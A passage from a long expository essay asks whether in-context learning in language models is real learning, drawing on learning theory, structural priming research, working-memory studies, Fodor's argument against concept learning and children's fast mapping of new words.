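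Tong and colleagues also consider familiar tasks with unfamiliar instructions. In Indian English, "please revert with the numbers" means "please reply with the numbers", but a model trained on a lot of code may associate "revert" with undoing something. Under Tong and colleagues' assumptions, enough demonstrations will outweigh a single unfamiliar instruction, because each demonstration adds evidence about the task and the instruction counts only once. If every demonstration comes with its own unfamiliar instruction, the misleading evidence can also grow.

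Small networks trained from scratch allow better-controlled tests because researchers know exactly what was in the training data. These networks can fit linear rules they have never seen, and *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) reports that they can do so even when the prompts differ somewhat from those in training. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023) found in *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts* that this ability persists under mild changes in the data but weakens under severe ones.

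### De Wynter's test

In September 2025, de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, approached the question through learning theory, the mathematical study of how programs generalize from examples. The definition is a version of probably approximately correct learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. Let *c* be the true rule and *f* the learner, which has seen examples drawn from a distribution *P*. The learner has learned the rule if, on new examples *E* from any other distribution *Q* over the same inputs, it probably makes few errors:

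$$\Pr\big[\text{error}(f,E)\le\epsilon\big]\ge 1-\delta,\qquad \text{error}(f,E)=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{x\in E}\mathbf{1}[f(x)\neq c(x)]$$

*ε* is the share of errors allowed and *δ* is the permitted chance of exceeding that share, both below one half. The definition doesn't restrict how the learner works. A language model together with its demonstrations can therefore be *f*, even though its weights don't change and nothing is retained after the prompt. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is, mathematically, a form of learning, and that only experiments can show how well it works.

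The formal argument doesn't fully support that conclusion. In Valiant's framework, a learner has to succeed on every rule in a class, so it can't just know the answer in advance. De Wynter replaces the class with a single rule and treats the two versions as equivalent. But the single-rule version, as written, would count a program that already computes the rule and has seen no examples, as well as a model that had only retrieved the rule. The case for learning therefore depends on whether the tasks are new to the model.

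De Wynter tried to ensure this with nine artificial tasks that used as little ordinary language as possible:

- deciding whether a string of zeros and ones has an even number of zeros (parity)
- finding the pattern "abcabb" in a string
- deciding whether one sequence of odd symbols is the reverse of another
- checking the result of a series of operations on a stack, a list that changes only at one end
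- checking whether a path through a network visits every point exactly once
- deciding whether some moves connect two parts of a path through a maze
- deciding whether some moves lead from the start of a maze to the exit
- checking the balance of a vending machine after some payments and purchases
- calculating that balance

Prompts contained up to 100 demonstrations, with different kinds of instruction or none. De Wynter mislabeled 5% of the data to check for memorization, so a model that had truly learned a task could score at most 95%. The main results are based on 1.89 million predictions per model.

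The four models tested averaged 94% on the pattern task with the best prompt and 80% on parity, but only 63% on finding the way out of the maze, where guessing gives about 50%, and 16% on calculating the balance. Accuracy generally peaked at 50 to 100 demonstrations. When de Wynter replaced the instructions with random words, the models did very badly at first but came close to their normal accuracy on several tasks once they had enough demonstrations. This fits Tong and colleagues' argument that a single instruction has less influence as demonstrations accumulate. The need for so many demonstrations also fits poorly with a simple retrieval view, since recognizing a familiar task shouldn't take 100 examples, although recognition could be slow when the notation is strange.

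A randomly initialized model scored zero on all five tasks de Wynter gave it. The ability to use the demonstrations therefore depends on pretraining, much as learning from instructions depends on knowing a language.

De Wynter then tested the models on data that differed increasingly from the demonstrations. In the reversal task, the average length grew from 86 characters to 567. Accuracy fell slightly with most prompts, and about three times as steeply with chain-of-thought prompts, which have the model write out its steps. Results also differed greatly between closely related tasks. A simple machine with a fixed number of states can solve both the pattern task and the maze task, but the models' best averages on the two differed by 31 points. In its ICLR 2026 conference version, *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* concludes that the models pick up regularities in the prompt and that this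 is "not a robust mechanism for learning".

The failures under distribution shift don't show whether the models learned. Valiant's framework tests a learner on the distribution its examples came from, so de Wynter's requirement is stricter. Except on parity, conventional methods such as decision trees also got worse on the shifted data, and nobody doubts that they learn. These methods beat the language models' best averages on some tasks (a small neural network reached 95% on parity), but they trained on 2,000 examples, while a prompt contained at most 100.

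The models tested are also old. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 date from 2023 and 2024, and they had to answer in three tokens or fewer except with chain-of-thought prompts. De Wynter left out reasoning models and expects them to do better, though still unevenly. The results are therefore a poor guide to what models can learn from a prompt in late 2026. De Wynter also sets aside psychological theories that require a learner to store knowledge and retrieve it later, because in-context learning doesn't do this, so the study doesn't rebut the enduring-change definition of learning.

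### How to distinguish retrieval from acquisition

Recombination, in which the prompt connects skills that were separate before, falls between retrieving a skill and acquiring one. The three accounts lead to different predictions.

| | What the demonstrations provide | What experiments should find | Closest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Which stored skill to use | The pairing of inputs and labels hardly matters, and a few demonstrations are enough | Small models with random labels (Min and colleagues) |
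| Recombination | How to connect stored skills | The pairing matters, and the task fails if one of the parts is missing | The foo/bar prompt (Gao and Gao) |
| Acquisition | Information that isn't in the weights | Accuracy keeps rising with more demonstrations, even when pretraining could not have supplied the answer | Private messages (Kossen and colleagues) |

Gao and Gao in effect tested for recombination by supplying the missing signal for third-letter rules, and their models improved. Retrieval of a complete skill wouldn't explain the improvement, because the models evidently had the matching procedure and lacked only one of its inputs. Lampinen and colleagues recommend measuring how the ability to learn a new task depends on that task's relation to the training tasks. That would be more informative than asking only whether a task is new, since almost any task is new in some respects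 and familiar in others.

Retrieval and acquisition differ in degree when measured by how much information the demonstrations have to supply. In the foo/bar prompt, a model that already knows it should sort sentences by pleasantness needs one more bit to determine which word goes with which class. If it first has to pick pleasantness out of a thousand equally likely distinctions, it needs about ten bits more. Learning two people's writing habits, or eight unknown coefficients in a regression rule, can take many more bits, and each further example makes the estimate more precise. A model that has worked out who wrote a stranger's messages has learned considerably more than the shopkeeper in Brussels, who learned about one bit from her customers.

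## The view that it is priming or the use of working memory

A model that works out who wrote a stranger's messages has used information from its prompt, but using information isn't always learning it. Someone who reads a six-digit login code off a phone and types it into a computer has usually forgotten it a minute later. They held the code in working memory, a limited store that briefly keeps information available for a task. Priming is a change in how someone processes one thing because they have just processed something related. For example, people recognize the word "nurse" faster after reading "doctor", but they haven't learned anything about nurses. In-context learning resembles both, so a skeptic can try to explain the effect of demonstrations without calling it learning.

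### How psychologists tell them apart

*Memory-Augmented Transformers* (2025), a review that compares transformers with the brain, distinguishes human memory systems by how much they hold, how long they hold it and how deeply they process it. Psychologists also ask whether people are aware of what they have retained and whether it survives a distraction. The table compares the usual answers for human memory with those for a language model's context, which is all the text the model can read when it predicts the next token.

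| | Priming | Working memory | Long-term learning | A model's context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | From moments to several days | Seconds, or longer with rehearsal | Up to a lifetime | As long as the software keeps it |
| Capacity | No clear limit | A few items | Very large | Thousands to millions of tokens |
| Awareness | Usually unnecessary | Usual | Sometimes | Unknown |
| Contents | A readiness to process something familiar | The information itself | Lasting knowledge or skill | Keys and values for every token |
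| After a distraction | Some kinds fade, others persist | Often gone | Still there | Still there, though similar material interferes |

The context doesn't match any of the human columns well.

### Structural priming in people

"The nurse gave the child the ball" and "The nurse gave the ball to the child" mean almost the same thing. Linguists call the pattern without "to" a double object and the pattern with "to" a prepositional dative. People who have just heard one pattern become more likely to use it, even with a different verb and different nouns. After hearing "gave the ball to the child", for instance, someone is more likely to describe a picture as "The student sent a letter to the professor". This effect is called structural priming, and the sentence that causes it is called the prime.

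Transient-activation theory, which Pickering and Branigan proposed in 1998, holds that a grammatical structure stays active for a short time after use and so is easier to use again. Implicit-learning theory holds that people constantly adjust their grammatical expectations without noticing. *Becoming Syntactic* (Chang, Dell and Bock, 2006) developed this theory with a neural network that produces sentences and learns from its prediction errors. The network kept learning while it processed a prime, and the resulting small weight changes made it more likely to reuse the prime's structure. Priming in this network is a side effect of the same process by which it learned grammar.

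The main reason to prefer the learning theory is that rarer structures prime more strongly, which is called the inverse frequency effect. English speakers use "give" mostly with a double object, so "gave the ball to the child" is more surprising than "gave the child the ball". As a made-up example, suppose a listener expects this prepositional pattern 20% of the time with "give" and 80% with "sell". When the pattern occurs, the error in the listener's expectation is 0.8 for "give" and 0.2 for "sell". If learning corrects a tenth of the error, the listener's preference for the pattern rises by 0.08 after "give" and 0.02 after "sell". Leftover activation should be the same in both cases, because it doesn't depend on what the listener expected. Experiments show that the more surprising version does prime people more strongly.

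Evidence about how long priming lasts is mixed. *Cross-linguistic syntactic priming as rational expectation for syntactic repetition* describes priming that fades after one unrelated sentence and priming that lasts for days, and treats the two theories as complementary. People with amnesia show structural priming even though they remember the sentences poorly, which suggests that it doesn't depend on conscious memory. But priming is considerably stronger when the verb is repeated, and this boost soon disappears. *Aligning Developmental and Processing Accounts of Implicit and Statistical Learning* explains that the boost is too large to come from gradual error correction, since weight changes of that size could destroy existing knowledge. Chang and colleagues attribute the boost to a separate, short-lived explicit memory.

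In the experiments in *The role of explicit memory in syntactic persistence*, people used the rarest structure less and less as the session went on. This fits the learning theory badly, because repeated exposure should have made them use it more.

### The inverse frequency effect in language models

Zhou, Frank and McCoy (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?*, used the effect to test whether models correct errors as they read. They treated priming as in-context learning in the broad sense, where the prime is the demonstration and the task is to reuse its structure. They built 92,400 pairs of prime and target sentences from 22 verbs, with no words shared within a pair, and measured the probability each model assigned to the two versions of the target. As a check, they also fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 model on single primes, which is explicit error correction,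 and this produced the effect.

When the prime came before the target in the context, every model showed priming. The three GPT-2 models showed no inverse frequency effect, three Llama 2 models showed it unevenly, and GPT-3 showed it most clearly, in sentences where the recipient was a pronoun ("gave him the ball"). In those sentences, changing the prime's structure moved GPT-3's preference by about 18 percentage points. Surprise had a smaller effect, with a fitted difference of about 8 points between a verb that always takes the prepositional pattern and one that never does. Zhou and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is error-driven, at least in this case. Gradient descent is one kind of error-driven learning, so the result supports, but does not prove, the view that models run gradient descent on their prompts.

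The conclusion depends on their stated assumption that only error correction can produce the effect. Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair (2024), in *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?*, also found the effect in language models but suggest that it comes from patterns human priming leaves in the training text. A model could have learned in pretraining that writers tend to repeat surprising structures, and could reproduce this like any other regularity. Priming in the models also differs from human priming in some ways. Sharing a preposition such as "to" strongly boosted priming in the models, which it doesn't do in people.

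A Bayesian reader would also show the inverse frequency effect. Suppose some writers like the prepositional pattern, which doubles its odds with every verb, and others dislike it, which halves them. With "give", where the usual odds are 1:4, writers who like the pattern use it a third of the time and the others use it a ninth of the time. Seeing the pattern with "give" therefore triples the odds that the writer likes it. With "sell", where the usual odds are 4:1, the two groups use it eight ninths and two thirds of the time, so seeing it raises those odds by only a third. The more surprising sentence is stronger evidence about the writer, and the calculation involves no error correction. So the inverse frequency effect counts against simple leftover activation, but it doesn't distinguish gradient descent from Bayesian inference in a model.

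The effect also depends on how one measures it. Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026), in *Patterns of Priming in Production*, had seven models complete sentences in their own words. Priming increased the rarer double objects more in relative terms, as the inverse frequency effect predicts, but it increased the commoner prepositional pattern more in absolute terms. (In the same way, a rise from 1% to 4% is a bigger multiple than a rise from 10% to 20%, but a smaller number of points.)

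### An error signal that the model doesn't use

In a May 2026 follow-up, *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank looked for the error signal inside the network. They gave Llama models several sentences with the same verb and structure and recorded the activations at the verb of the last one. They averaged these into a function vector, which they call a steering vector, and added it at the verb of a new sentence that had no context. In a 40-layer model, vectors from layer 15 onward made the model favor the structure of the original sentences, so the vector alone was enough to cause priming.

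It did not produce the inverse frequency effect. Verbs that usually take the prepositional pattern pushed the model further toward that pattern, when surprise should have made them push less. Zhou and colleagues then looked in the vectors for a signed error,

$$e=b-s$$

where *b* is how strongly the verb favors the prepositional pattern, from 0 to 1, and *s* is 1 if the prime used that pattern and 0 if it didn't. In the earlier example, the error is −0.8 for "give" and −0.2 for "sell". The vectors did contain this information, and editing it shifted the model's choices in the way error-driven learning predicts. But inserting the vectors unedited didn't make the model use it that way.

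The finding is less striking than it may sound, because the error is the difference between the verb's bias and the prime's structure, which the vectors already encode. Even so, later layers seem to combine the two, because editing the error had no significant effect in the early layers, where both were already detectable. Zhou and colleagues compare the function vector to transient activation and suggest that the error-driven part of in-context learning may need something more like the implicit weight changes that Dherin and colleagues described, though such a change exists for any effect of context. They took vectors from only one position in the sentence and acknowledge that other positions might capture more.

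### When priming is a kind of learning

If Chang and colleagues are right that structural priming in people is itself learning, then calling in-context learning "only priming" does not show that it isn't learning. *What is the next structure?* describes a rival theory that also treats priming as learning but does not rely on error correction alone. On that theory, each use of a structure raises its resting level of activation in long-term memory. *Tracking priming-induced language recovery in aphasia with pre-trained language models* notes that priming lasts across sessions in children and adults, and studies it in people recovering language after brain damage.

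A skeptic can answer that psychologists count priming in humans as learning partly because it lasts. In people, priming's sensitivity to surprise and its persistence both point to a change in the language system. In language models, priming can be sensitive to surprise without persisting, so its sensitivity is not evidence that it persists.

Priming also explains the foo/bar prompt poorly. Leftover activation of the labels should favor "bar", and answering correctly requires tracking which label goes with which kind of sentence. Holding an arbitrary pairing like this for a short time is a typical use of working memory.

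### Two ways of learning in one network

Psychologists usually think of working memory as more than storage. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes it as a limited mechanism that selects, maintains and transforms information under active control, and calls the standard context window a "passive, read-only buffer" by comparison. This description understates what the cache holds, which includes the results of processing as well as the words. In Gao and Gao's models, for example, the key at each label encoded the class of the sentence before it. But a standard transformer can't revise those entries later and can only add more text.

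Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, make the most detailed case for comparing in-context learning with working memory. They start by observing that people learn in two different ways. Someone can learn in a minute how a chess knight moves but may need years to develop a feel for complex positions. Many psychologists attribute the two kinds of learning to separate systems, a fast one that finds rules and a slow one that works by trial and error.

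The effect of example order is one piece of evidence for this. People learn two categories better from blocked examples (all of one category, then all of the other) when a simple rule separates them, and from interleaved examples (the categories mixed) when no simple rule does.

Russin and colleagues tested whether a single transformer could show both patterns. Each item had two features, comparable to the length and angle of a line. Each feature had eight possible values, which made 64 items. An item's category depended on one feature in the rule-like condition and on both in the rotated condition. The network studied 32 items, blocked or interleaved, and then classified the rest.

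They first trained networks from scratch on these tasks. This isolated in-weight learning, the change in a network's weights caused by training data. They then trained other networks on 12,000 rule-like tasks, froze the weights and put new tasks in the context. Finally, they let these networks learn from the context and through weight changes at the same time.

| How the network could learn | Simple rule | No simple rule |
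|---|---|---|
| In-weight only | Interleaving helped | Interleaving helped |
| In-context only | Learned well, and blocking helped | Struggled |
| Both | Blocking helped, at least early on | Interleaving helped |

The bottom row matches people. Interleaving helps in-weight learning because, when the examples come in blocks, training on the second category overwrites what the network learned about the first. When in-context learning succeeds, the network makes few errors and its weights barely change, so little is overwritten. When in-context learning fails, the errors cause larger weight changes and in-weight learning takes over.

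Russin and colleagues confirmed that the benefit of blocking appeared because all the practice tasks were blocked, so it was partly built in. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 provide better evidence, since nobody had trained them for these tasks. They had to learn where colored animals belonged on a grid, with color giving one coordinate and species the other. After seeing nine of the 25 combinations, they had to place the other 16. In the original human study, 47 of 58 people managed this with blocked examples and 36 of 60 with interleaved ones. Both language models did well and, like people, did better with blocking. When the researchers rotated the grid, so that color and species each affected both coordinates, both models did badly. A network with only in-weight learning could memorize the nine examples but couldn't place new combinations.

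### Flexibility and retention

Russin and colleagues next blocked the network's attention to randomly chosen examples in its context, to imitate a heavier load on working memory. The network generalized less well from the context, learned more slowly and made more errors. But those errors caused larger weight changes, and the network later did better on the examples it had studied when tested without context. Human experiments show a similar trade-off. When people can keep everything they need in working memory, they learn associations quickly and their brains show weaker signals of prediction error, but they remember the associations less well afterward.

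Russin and colleagues call both processes learning, although they compare one to working memory and say that it can also be understood as inference. They see working memory as part of how people learn, so for them a model's use of something like it is no reason to deny that the model learns. Soderstrom and Bjork could read the same trade-off differently, because they call fast gains with poor retention performance rather than learning.

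The comparison also fits less well for language models in ordinary use, because their weights are frozen, so in-weight learning can't take over when in-context learning fails.

### Interference within a context

Earlier information in a prompt can also interfere with the use of later information. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on linear rules and quadratic rules, which use the squares of the inputs. They wrote prompts that switched without warning from examples of one rule to examples of an unrelated rule of the other type. The more linear examples came first, the worse the networks generally predicted the quadratic rule. Adding quadratic examples improved the predictions, but each additional example helped less.

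Training order also mattered. Networks trained on linear rules and then on quadratic ones recovered fastest from this switch, and those trained on both in random order recovered least. But the networks trained in sequence did much worse when the switch went the other way, apparently because they had partly forgotten how to handle linear rules. None of the training prompts contained a switch. A statistician who assumed that all the examples came from one rule would make similar mistakes, so the interference could come from a wrong assumption about the data rather than from limited memory.

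Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, used a test from working-memory research and found that old information interferes with recall in large language models. The models read a list in which the values of 46 keys changed repeatedly, so that "visual art" might be paired with "Pollock" and later with "seascape", and then had to give each key's latest value. Their accuracy fell steadily as updates accumulated, whereas people's accuracy in such tests usually levels off. It fell mostly because the models answered with old values, and telling them to ignore those values barely helped. Wang and Sun think the models have a capacity limit like that of working memory, separate from the length of text they can read.

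The models' errors don't quite match people's, however. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, asked 39 models for the first value of each key as well as the latest. In people, new material usually disrupts memory of old material more than the reverse, but every model recalled the first value better. When each key had taken 300 values, average accuracy was 25% for the first and 3% for the latest. Claude 4.5 Opus recalled the two nearly equally well.

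In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) investigated whether models that answer with an old value have lost the current one or failed to select it. In two open models that had made this error, a simple classifier could still read the current value from the activations, giving it an average probability of over 80%. Redirecting attention toward the current value corrected most of these errors. Newer models do better on simple lists, but they can still fail on long chains of changes. After 2,048 operations in a warehouse or software log, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the current state correctly in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18. Both got all 40 right when given the final state directly.

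The errors in the open models are more like walking to the spot where you parked yesterday, in a garage you have used for years, than like losing an item because working memory is full. You remember both spots, but the wrong one comes to mind. Interference of this kind is common in long-term memory, and Chattaraj and Raj adapted their test from experiments in which people learn one partner for a word and then another. The interference therefore doesn't show that a model is using working memory instead of learning.

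Learning can be described as acquiring information that working memory then holds, so the same event can involve both. A waiter who has just heard that the customers at table four want the fish has learned their order and is keeping it in working memory. The waiter already knew what fish was, though, so this case leaves open whether examples can ever give a learner a new concept.

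## Fodor's argument that new concepts cannot be learned

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued for over thirty years that nobody can learn a new concept from examples. He thought people can use examples to find out which of their concepts a new word stands for, but not to learn a concept they lack. A concept here is whatever a person needs to think of something as being of a certain kind. For example, a person needs the concept RED (philosophers write the names of concepts in capitals) to think of a tomato as red. If Fodor is right, neither language models nor people can learn new concepts, whether from a prompt or from experience.

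### The argument

Fodor first made the argument in *The Language of Thought* (1975), a book claiming that the mind computes in a language-like code of its own. Niyogi and Snedeker (2005), in *Solutions to Fodor’s Puzzle of Concept Acquisition*, transcribe a talk in which he summarized it in three steps:

1. Learning a concept means forming hypotheses about it and testing them against experience.
2. Nobody can form a hypothesis without already having the concepts in it, so nobody can learn a primitive concept (one that isn't built from other concepts) in this way.
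3. Most concepts are primitive.

It follows that people don't learn most of their concepts. Fodor defended the first step by saying that nobody had proposed an alternative. He thought the second was already familiar, since Locke and Hume had assumed it.

Most of the controversy was about the third. *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) explains that by 1981 Fodor had reviewed many attempts to define everyday concepts in terms of simpler ones. He concluded that they had all failed, except for concepts designed to be definable, such as PRIME NUMBER. By this reasoning, even CARBURETOR was primitive and therefore unlearned. Fodor admitted that he was not convinced himself.

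Fodor also used the argument against the psychologist Jean Piaget, in a debate that Piattelli Palmarini organized in October 1975 and published in 1980. Piaget held that children pass through stages, each with more powerful concepts than the last. Norbert Hornstein (2014), in *Nativism, Rationalism and Empiricism-1*, defends Fodor's reply that children may well pass through such stages but can't get from one to the next by learning, because they would need the later stage's concepts to state the hypotheses they were testing. New concepts could still mature, as teeth do. Fodor thought that theories of learning explain only how experience fixes beliefs, and that a theory of how concepts change would have to describe "how the environment selects among the innately specified concepts".

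### What a dax is

Suppose a learner is trying to work out what "dax" means. She has the concepts SMALL, RED and ROUND, and can join any two of them with "and" or "or". This gives her nine possible rules, three with one concept, three with "and" and three with "or". Someone shows her a small blue cube and says it is a dax. Only SMALL, SMALL OR RED and SMALL OR ROUND fit. Then she hears that a large red cube is a dax too, which leaves only SMALL OR RED.

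She can now sort objects in a way she may never have before. But according to Fodor's 1975 argument, she has only gained a belief about which things are daxes. Her expressive power, meaning everything she could represent by combining her primitives, has not changed.

Without the concept RED, she would have failed, because none of her rules could distinguish a large red cube from a large blue one. If only the red cube was a dax, none of her rules would fit, and more examples wouldn't help.

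### Triggering

Cain explains in *50,000 Innate Concepts* that an innate concept in Fodor's sense may be unusable until some experience triggers it, so Fodor didn't think that babies have thoughts about carburetors. Triggering differs from learning, in which experience provides evidence, as seeing cows provides evidence of what COW applies to. A triggering experience only sets off a process, and it need not have anything to do with the resulting concept. Rule and Piantadosi give the example of someone who acquires SATURN on first seeing a swan. Fodor's own examples of acquiring a concept without learning it included surgery, a pill and a blow to the head.

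Fodor still believed that most everyday concepts are primitive, but the version of his argument in *LOT 2* (2008) doesn't depend on this and rules out learning even complex concepts. To test whether daxes are the things that are small or red, the learner has to think of things as small or red. But anyone who can do that already has the concept SMALL OR RED, so she had it before she confirmed the hypothesis.

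Fodor no longer concluded that concepts are innate. Instead, he suggested that people learn a stereotype, such as the typical features of a dog, and that a brain process other than learning then produces the concept. Margolis and Laurence (2011) point out in *Learning Matters* that if people learn stereotypes by testing hypotheses, then by Fodor's own reasoning they must already have those stereotypes. If people learn stereotypes some other way, they might learn concepts the same way. This seems a fatal objection to holding both that stereotypes are learned and that concepts can't be.

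### Can a learner build a new concept from old ones?

Margolis and Laurence's main reply to the 2008 argument is about timing. They imagine a dancer who has missed a class and watches the others perform Maxwell's Rant, a Scottish country dance with eight figures. She corrects her idea of the sequence each time she watches, until she realizes that she has left out only one figure. She is already confident of the other seven, so when she adds the missing one, she has the complete sequence in mind for the first time. She had all her evidence before she had the finished concept, so the process isn't circular. Even if she formed the concept first and checked it afterward, she could still have learned it over the whole period.

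They also deny that all learning is hypothesis testing. People don't learn a phone number by guessing it and looking for evidence that the guess is right. Someone who has the concepts BLACK and SWAN and sees a black swan for the first time will probably form the concept BLACK SWAN immediately.

Deigan (2021), in *Don’t Trust Fodor’s Guide in Monte Carlo*, gives another reason to distinguish being able to form a concept from having it. In many models of concept learning, the learner draws hypotheses at random. She might come up with SMALL OR RED once and not again for a very long time, so she can't reliably think of it until she gives it a label.

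These replies work well for complex concepts, but they don't answer the original argument about primitive concepts, because the dancer already knew what each figure was and the dax learner already had the concept RED.

### Can anyone learn a new primitive?

Laurence and Margolis (2002), in *Radical Concept Nativism*, argued that people can learn primitive concepts too. Their account, which the 2011 paper develops, uses Fodor's own theory of what makes a concept about something. Roughly, ZEBRA is about zebras because zebras reliably activate it. A child who sees a zebra records its shape, stripes and way of moving, and links them to a new mental symbol. The child also assumes that animals of one kind share some hidden nature, and so would stop calling the animal a zebra after learning it was a painted horse. Together, the recorded features and this assumption keep the symbol tied to zebras.

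The stripes don't define ZEBRA, so the concept can be primitive, and the child never tests a hypothesis about which concept it is. The innate part is a general ability to form animal concepts, which would have produced GIRAFFE if the child had met giraffes. Fodor replied that the child learns some facts about zebras but acquires the concept without learning it. This reply is weak, because the concept comes from information about zebras rather than from something like a blow to the head. However, Margolis and Laurence present their account as a sketch and have worked it out mainly for natural kinds such as animals.

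The psychologist Susan Carey has proposed that children acquire number concepts in a different way, which she calls bootstrapping. Children first learn "one, two, three" as a list of words without number meanings. They then match the first few words to small sets of objects, which they can already represent, and extend the pattern to the rest of the list. Carey thinks the resulting concepts go beyond anything innate. Georges Rey objects that if children can build number concepts from what they have, they could already express those concepts in principle, and bootstrapping only brings that ability into use.

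Carey answered that possession in Rey's sense is "unproblematic, but empty". Even someone who thinks almost nothing is innate will agree that people are born able to acquire the concepts they end up with. A commenter on Hornstein's post makes the same point with the concept SMARTPHONE. Louis XIV could presumably have acquired it if he had been born recently, but it would be odd to say he had it.

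### What "new" can mean

Rule and Piantadosi distinguish several things that people might mean by learning a new concept. One is gaining expressive power. They agree with Fodor that learning can't provide this, but they think humans have none left to gain. People can learn to work by hand with systems that can carry out any possible computation, so human minds can in principle represent any computation and, if concepts are computations, any concept.

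When memory is limited, however, learning can make new thoughts possible in practice. Suppose someone can combine at most five symbols at a time. She can't form a concept that takes six. But if she learns two groups of three and gives each a name, she can express the same concept with two symbols.

Possession can also be a matter of degree. For a concept *c*, let *T*(*c*) be the information needed to specify it and *R*(*c*) the part that the learner still has to get from outside. Then

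$$\text{degree of possession of }c = T(c)-R(c)$$

They illustrate this with word processors. The text of *The Hobbit* contains about 587,000 bits of information, and someone using an ordinary word processor has to type in nearly all of it. If the word processor instead had nineteen unlabeled buttons that each inserted one chapter, the user would have to supply only the order of the chapters, which takes log₂(19!) ≈ 57 bits. Both programs can display the book, but the second already contains almost all of the information in it.

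If the dax learner starts with nine equally likely rules, she needs log₂ 9 ≈ 3.2 bits of information to pick out the right one, and after two examples she needs none. Measured this way, the change in belief that Fodor contrasted with concept learning counts as a small amount of concept learning.

| Position | What is new for the dax learner |
|---|---|
| Fodor, 1975 | A belief about daxes, with no gain in expressive power |
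| Fodor, 1981 | Perhaps the concept SMALL OR RED, if her mind could use it only as a hypothesis until she confirmed it |
| Fodor, 2008 | Only the belief, because she needed the concept to test the rule |
| Margolis and Laurence | The concept SMALL OR RED, if she first put it together in response to the examples |
| Rule and Piantadosi | A greater degree of possession of SMALL OR RED |

The measure is easy to satisfy, since a word processor fully possesses *The Hobbit* once someone has typed it in. The measure also doesn't distinguish learning from triggering, because either could supply the missing bits. Rule and Piantadosi answer that Bayesian models show how evidence can supply those bits rationally. That is a reasonable answer, but it means we can't tell from the measure alone whether something has learned.

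### Fodor's argument and the frozen network

Some researchers have applied Fodor's ideas to neural networks whose weights change in training. *On the impossibility of acquiring more powerful structures* (1986) used a simple network to argue that more powerful structures can emerge through self-organization. In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) tested image-recognition networks against conditions that Fodor set for concepts in 1998. They left out his condition that many concepts are learned, because they thought few people would dispute that modern systems "learn" concepts (their quotation marks). None of these works discusses prompts, so applying the argument to in-context learning means extrapolating from them.

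If the Bayesian account is right and a model uses its demonstrations to choose among hypotheses fixed by pretraining, Fodor's argument implies that the model, like the dax learner, gains no new primitive concept from the prompt. The model may still learn something. Fodor accepted that people form beliefs by testing hypotheses against evidence, which is close to what the model does on this account. He thought all learning consists of selecting hypotheses in this way, so the objection that the model "only selects" a hypothesis doesn't, on his view, show that it isn't learning.

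Fodor's contrast between learning and triggering is more useful to the skeptic. When a small model does about as well with random labels as with correct ones, it isn't using the pairing of sentences and labels as evidence for the rule. The demonstrations then work partly like a trigger, although their format and subject are still evidence about the task.

Transplanting a function vector is more like Fodor's surgery. The model starts naming capitals because researchers have altered its activations, without any evidence in its prompt that this is the task. In the run that supplied the vector, the same pattern of activations arose from demonstrations. If the contrast between learning and surgery applies to models at all, the same pattern can result from learning in one run and from something like surgery in another, and we can tell which only from the pattern's history.

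Margolis and Laurence suggest three marks of typical learning, though not as a definition. The learner changes in response to its environment, it does so through a system whose function is to respond in that way, and what it learns is related in content to what it experienced. The foo/bar prompt seems to have the first and third marks, if the prompt counts as environment. The second depends on whether training can give attention heads a function, as evolution gave one to the eye. Training plausibly can, since it rewarded better predictions and so shaped the heads that use earlier text.

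### Would the same reasoning deny learning to people?

Rule and Piantadosi point out that the structure of a neural network fixes its possible weight settings before training begins, and training only chooses among them. So if choosing from a fixed set can't count as learning, GPT-3 learned nothing in pretraining either. By the same reasoning, people would never learn anything, because a brain can be in only a finite, though enormous, number of states.

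Hornstein accepts that every learner needs a given set of possible hypotheses and calls the point a tautology. The cognitive scientist Amy Perfors, whom he criticizes, calls it "true but trivial". Since every learner needs such a set, a frozen network's need for one can't be a reason to deny that it learns.

In 1950, Alan Turing discussed a similar puzzle about how a machine's rules can change through learning if they must determine from the start how it will react to anything that happens to it. He answered that learning changes only more modest rules, "claiming only an ephemeral validity". This fits a frozen transformer well, since its weights are the fixed rules and the pairing of "foo" with pleasant sentences is a temporary rule that lasts only as long as the context.

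The argument does identify a real limit, however. Gao and Gao's models failed on third-letter rules, much as a learner without the concept RED would fail to learn a meaning of "dax" that depends on it. Further training might have supplied the signal the models lacked, but more demonstrations didn't.

If Fodor is right, people can't learn primitive concepts either, so the frozen network is no worse off than they are in this respect. If Laurence and Margolis are right, a child can learn a primitive such as ZEBRA, and whether a model can do anything similar within a context is an empirical question. Kossen and colleagues' models may have partly done this with the private messages, unless they relied entirely on stylistic features they could already detect.

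Many everyday cases don't require a new primitive. Rule and Piantadosi teach their readers the word "fierljeppen", a Dutch sport in which people jump onto a pole standing in a canal and try to vault as far as possible across the water. Most readers already have all the concepts in that explanation, and one sentence is enough for them to start using the word.

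## New words: young children and language models

An adult who reads one sentence about fierljeppen can use the word right away but may forget it within a week. Psychologists have studied the same pattern in young children since the 1970s. In the first step, called fast mapping, a child forms an initial link between a new word and its meaning after one or a few exposures. Fast mapping is probably the closest human parallel to a model's use of a new word from its prompt. Psychologists usually discuss it as part of word learning, although the link often doesn't last.

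### One exposure to "chromium"

Carey and Bartlett (1978), in *Acquiring a Single New Word*, examined how much children can pick up from hearing a word once when nobody is trying to teach it to them. While setting up for snacks, for example, a nursery-school teacher would show a child two trays, one red and one olive green, and say, "Bring me the chromium one. Not the red one, the chromium one." The child could fetch the right tray without noticing the new word, because "not the red one" was enough to identify it.

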